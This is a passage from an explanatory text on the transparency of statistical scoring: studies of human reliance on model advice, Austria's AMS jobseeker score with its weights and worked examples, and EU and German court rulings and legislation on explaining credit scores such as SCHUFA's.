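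### Whether people notice mistakes in simple models

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether readable models help people notice errors. The paper reports four experiments with 3,800 participants. In the main task, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model, which calculated each price as a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about the apartment. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the facts and the model's price.

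People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at working out what price it would give. But they were no better at following the model when it was right, and seeing the weights made people worse at correcting it when it was badly wrong. One apartment had three bathrooms but only one bedroom, and the model priced it much too high. Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to that price than those who couldn't. The researchers suspected that information overload led people to study the weights instead of the odd apartment. Pointing out the unusual facts helped people correct the model's mistake.

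This result is more worrying for loan officers and judges than for the people they score. The participants judged strangers' apartments, whereas an applicant knows how many late payments she has had and has a strong reason to look for mistakes. She has less of an advantage in judging a weight, because she can learn very little about 20,000 others from her own case.

Later experiments suggest that people do check when checking is easy and worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) report five studies in which 731 people had to find the way out of a maze with help from a fallible AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made a hard maze much easier to check, and higher pay also made a difference. A short scoring sheet makes it similarly easy to check the arithmetic, but no easier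 to check whether a weight fits the data.

People may also object to the wrong things. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Jakob Schoeffer, Maria De-Arteaga and Niklas Kühl asked participants to guess people's occupations from short biographies, with advice from an AI. Explanations that highlighted words associated with gender led participants to overrule the AI more often, while explanations that highlighted words relevant to the job led them to trust it. Neither kind helped them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found no clear sign that explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI. Those experiments are only indirect evidence about scorecards, because most of them used more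 complicated models.

### Austria's jobseeker score

In 2018 Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced that it would use a statistical model to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. People with at least a 66 percent chance of three months' work within seven months would go into a high group. Those with less than a 25 percent chance of six months' work within two years would go into a low group, and everyone else would go into a middle group. The AMS planned to concentrate its more expensive help, such as training, on the middle group and give the low group cheaper support from outside advice centers.

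The research firm that built the model, Synthesis Forschung, published a description of it in October 2018, with the weights for one version of the short-term score. These are some of them:

| Fact about the jobseeker | Weight |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Care duties (counted only for women) | −0.15 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Few days in work in recent years | −0.74 |
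| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| One earlier case with the AMS | +0.65 |

The calculation starts at 0.10, adds the weights that apply, and turns the total into a chance with the formula

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

where e is about 2.718. Take four Austrian jobseekers who have each completed an apprenticeship and had one earlier case with the AMS, and to whom none of the model's other deductions apply:

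| Jobseeker | Total | Chance of work |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 35 | 0.90 | 71 percent |
| Woman, 35 | 0.76 | 68 percent |
| Woman, 35, with care duties | 0.61 | 65 percent |
| Woman, 55, with care duties | 0.04 | 51 percent |

Care duties move the 35-year-old woman from the high group to the middle one, which under the AMS's plan would have given her better access to training. So a reader can't tell from a negative weight whether a fact hurts the person. People who fell from the middle group into the low one had the most to lose, and that drop depended on a separate long-term score.

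Journalists and researchers objected strongly to the deductions for women, carers and older people. Johannes Kopf, who heads the AMS, replied that the weights described the labor market and that the AMS had not invented the disadvantage these weights measured. He also argued that women would benefit, because many would be in the middle group.

His reply is a reasonable defense of the weights as predictions. If employers are less likely to hire women over 50, a model that ignores this will overestimate those women's chances. But his reply doesn't justify using the prediction to decide who gets training. The score estimated only a person's chance of finding a job, and someone with a poor chance might gain more from a course than someone who would probably have found work anyway. A better test of the plan would have been to estimate how much each kind of support improved different people's chances.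 Changing the −0.14 weight would not resolve this objection, because the problem is what the model was built to predict.

The deduction for being a woman was the most visible weight, but it was far from the largest. The deduction for few days in work was more than five times as large, and it would also affect many women who had stopped working to raise children. If the AMS had deleted the item for sex, the other weights would probably have reflected part of the difference between men and women. Critics did look beyond that weight. Doris Allhutter and colleagues (2020) argued in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* that the whole design reflected a policy of saving money.

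Austria's data protection authority opened a case on its own initiative and in August 2020 prohibited the AMS from using the system from January 2021 without a proper legal basis. The authority considered the scoring a serious form of profiling and doubted that busy caseworkers would depart from its results. The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban in December 2020, partly because the caseworker was supposed to have the final say. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside in December 2023. It wanted the lower court to find out how much caseworkers would rely on the score in practice, since a score that largely determined the result could itself count as an automated decision. The national launch planned for January 2021 didn't take place.

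Publication let people dispute the weights and the target before the AMS used the system to make decisions nationwide. Few of the scores discussed so far received such early scrutiny. But nobody can say how much publication contributed to the ban, because the authority could have objected to the missing legal basis without knowing any of the weights. The courts didn't decide whether −0.14 was a fair weight. The model also had dozens of versions for different groups of jobseekers, and the public saw the weights for very few of them. A woman who disagreed with her group could have asked her caseworker to change it, but the caseworker had no power to remove the deduction for everyone else.

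### Why a formula may not count as an explanation

The Supreme Administrative Court could draw on a judgment from the EU's Court of Justice two weeks earlier. The GDPR bars companies and public bodies from making important decisions about people solely by automated means, with some exceptions. When a company does make such a decision, the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved."

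For years this helped little with credit scores. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* describes how banks referred refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that it only supplied a probability and the bank made the decision. In case C-634/21, decided on December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Refused customers could therefore ask SCHUFA for an explanation. Huertas adds that if a customer contests the decision, a lender relying on such a score must be able to show that someone genuinely reviewed the customer's case.

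The second case, C-203/22, concerned what the explanation has to contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. A court in Vienna sent questions to the Court of Justice in February 2022 and received the answer on February 27, 2025. Austria's Federal Administrative Court had put an unrelated complaint against a credit bureau on hold until the ruling.

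The Court of Justice held that a company must explain, concisely and in terms the person can understand, which of her data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation doesn't meet this duty. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

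Few people could do anything with the "−0.15" and the exponential function in the Austrian jobseeker formula. The 35-year-old woman would learn more from comparing her own 65 percent with the cut-off of 66 and with the 68 percent she would have had without care duties. The hypothetical lender's sheet is easier to use, since most applicants can multiply by 3, 2 and 1, but they might still need to know that the lender counts only open accounts.

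Explaining a decision doesn't justify the weights used to make it, so the Court of Justice's standard makes it much easier to contest an input than a weight.

### The German rulings of October 2026

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied these judgments on October 21, 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the letter one claimant received in 2023. It gave him a basic score of 20.22 percent and a table of the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies. His estimated chance of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent across inquiries from the same bank, and the letter didn't explain why. SCHUFA had rated each group of data, such as past payment problems, on a scale from "++" to "–".

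An appeals court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to tell the claimant how it weighted the criteria that affected his score most. The Federal Court of Justice overturned the order and sent the case back, partly because the order's wording was too vague. It also held that SCHUFA owes him a detailed explanation of a score only if a company relied heavily on it in a decision that significantly affected him. SCHUFA says it calculated the basic score only to inform him. If so, it doesn't have to explain that score.

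The court made it much easier to prove that a company relied on a score. A claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent the company a score and that the company made an unfavorable decision around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive, and SCHUFA has to cast doubt on this. Several appeals courts had required more proof. When SCHUFA has a duty to explain a score, it must say how it arrived at its ratings and how it weighted the groups of data against one another. It must also address obvious discrepancies, such as widely differing scores for the same bank.

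But the court decided that the GDPR doesn't entitle people to an explanation of how scientifically reliable a score is. A claimant may therefore learn how much weight his payment history carried but not whether the evidence supports that weight, which he would need to know to contest it. Nicolas (2026) notes in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that it is still undecided how detailed the explanation must be, because the Dresden court has to hear the cases again.

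*Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* criticizes the court for giving people a right to see how a score is calculated only after they have lost a loan or an apartment. The criticism is fair if the aim is to let the public examine weights before they do harm, as Austrians could with the jobseeker score. The easier burden of proof still helps people who have already been refused. The ruling matters more for scores whose formulas remain unpublished than for SCHUFA's new score, because anyone can look up the points for its twelve items.

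### Who can get a weight changed

People have challenged the contents of their scores in court. In a case that reached the OLG Nürnberg (2025), a regional appeals court, a man wanted to stop a credit bureau from using certain facts to calculate his scores. The lower court had dismissed his claim, mainly because it thought producing the scores didn't violate the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The OLG München (2025) saw no basis for a general ban on automated scoring unless the claimant could point to specific unlawful processing or a specific failure to weigh his interests properly. Either is difficult to identify for someone who doesn't know how the bureau weights his data.

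Organizations are better placed to do this work. Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs (SVRV) recommended in *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring* that providers disclose the main facts they use and, if possible, how much each one counts, without violating trade secrets. Where a score is too complex for ordinary consumers, the council wanted consumer groups as well as regulators to be able to understand it. Gigerenzer, Rebitschek and Wagner went further in *Eine vermessene Gesellschaft braucht Transparenz*, calling for providers of sensitive scores to disclose every fact and weight to the people they score. But they thought the underlying problem was weak oversight by regulators with too few staff and too little equipment.

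That seems right about weights in particular. A regulator with access to the past cases can test whether 94 points is reasonable for a long stay at one address, and it can order a change that applies to everyone, as the court did with Idaho's care budgets.

Legislatures can change the items in a score directly. Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act took effect on November 20, 2026. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) lists age, sex, name, account movements and address data among the facts that scores may no longer include. Schaaf's *Schufa* (2026) reports that SCHUFA now has to disclose what influences its score most. According to vzbv, an earlier version of the section had reached parliament in May 2024 but stalled when the governing coalition broke up. Parliament passed the final version on April 17, 2026, as part of a consumer credit law (iff,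 *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe*, 2026). While the law was still a draft, Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's trade association, objected to an absolute ban on address data.

The new section has a narrower direct effect than such a list suggests. The Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026) explains that it applies directly only to automated decisions, where it creates an exception to the GDPR's ban. Other scoring needs a separate legal basis. Germany's data protection authorities say in the paper that companies relying on their legitimate interests should still take the section's lists into account, even if a person makes the final decision. A bank whose staff really decide each case can therefore more easily argue for using a listed fact than one that lets the score decide.

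The ban on address data could affect SCHUFA's published sheet, which gives up to 94 points for time at the current address. Lawmakers may have meant mainly to stop scores that penalize people for living in poor neighborhoods, and SCHUFA can argue that the date someone moved in is a different kind of fact. If a court or regulator disagreed, SCHUFA would have to remove the item for everyone whose score leads to an automated decision, including people who never complained.
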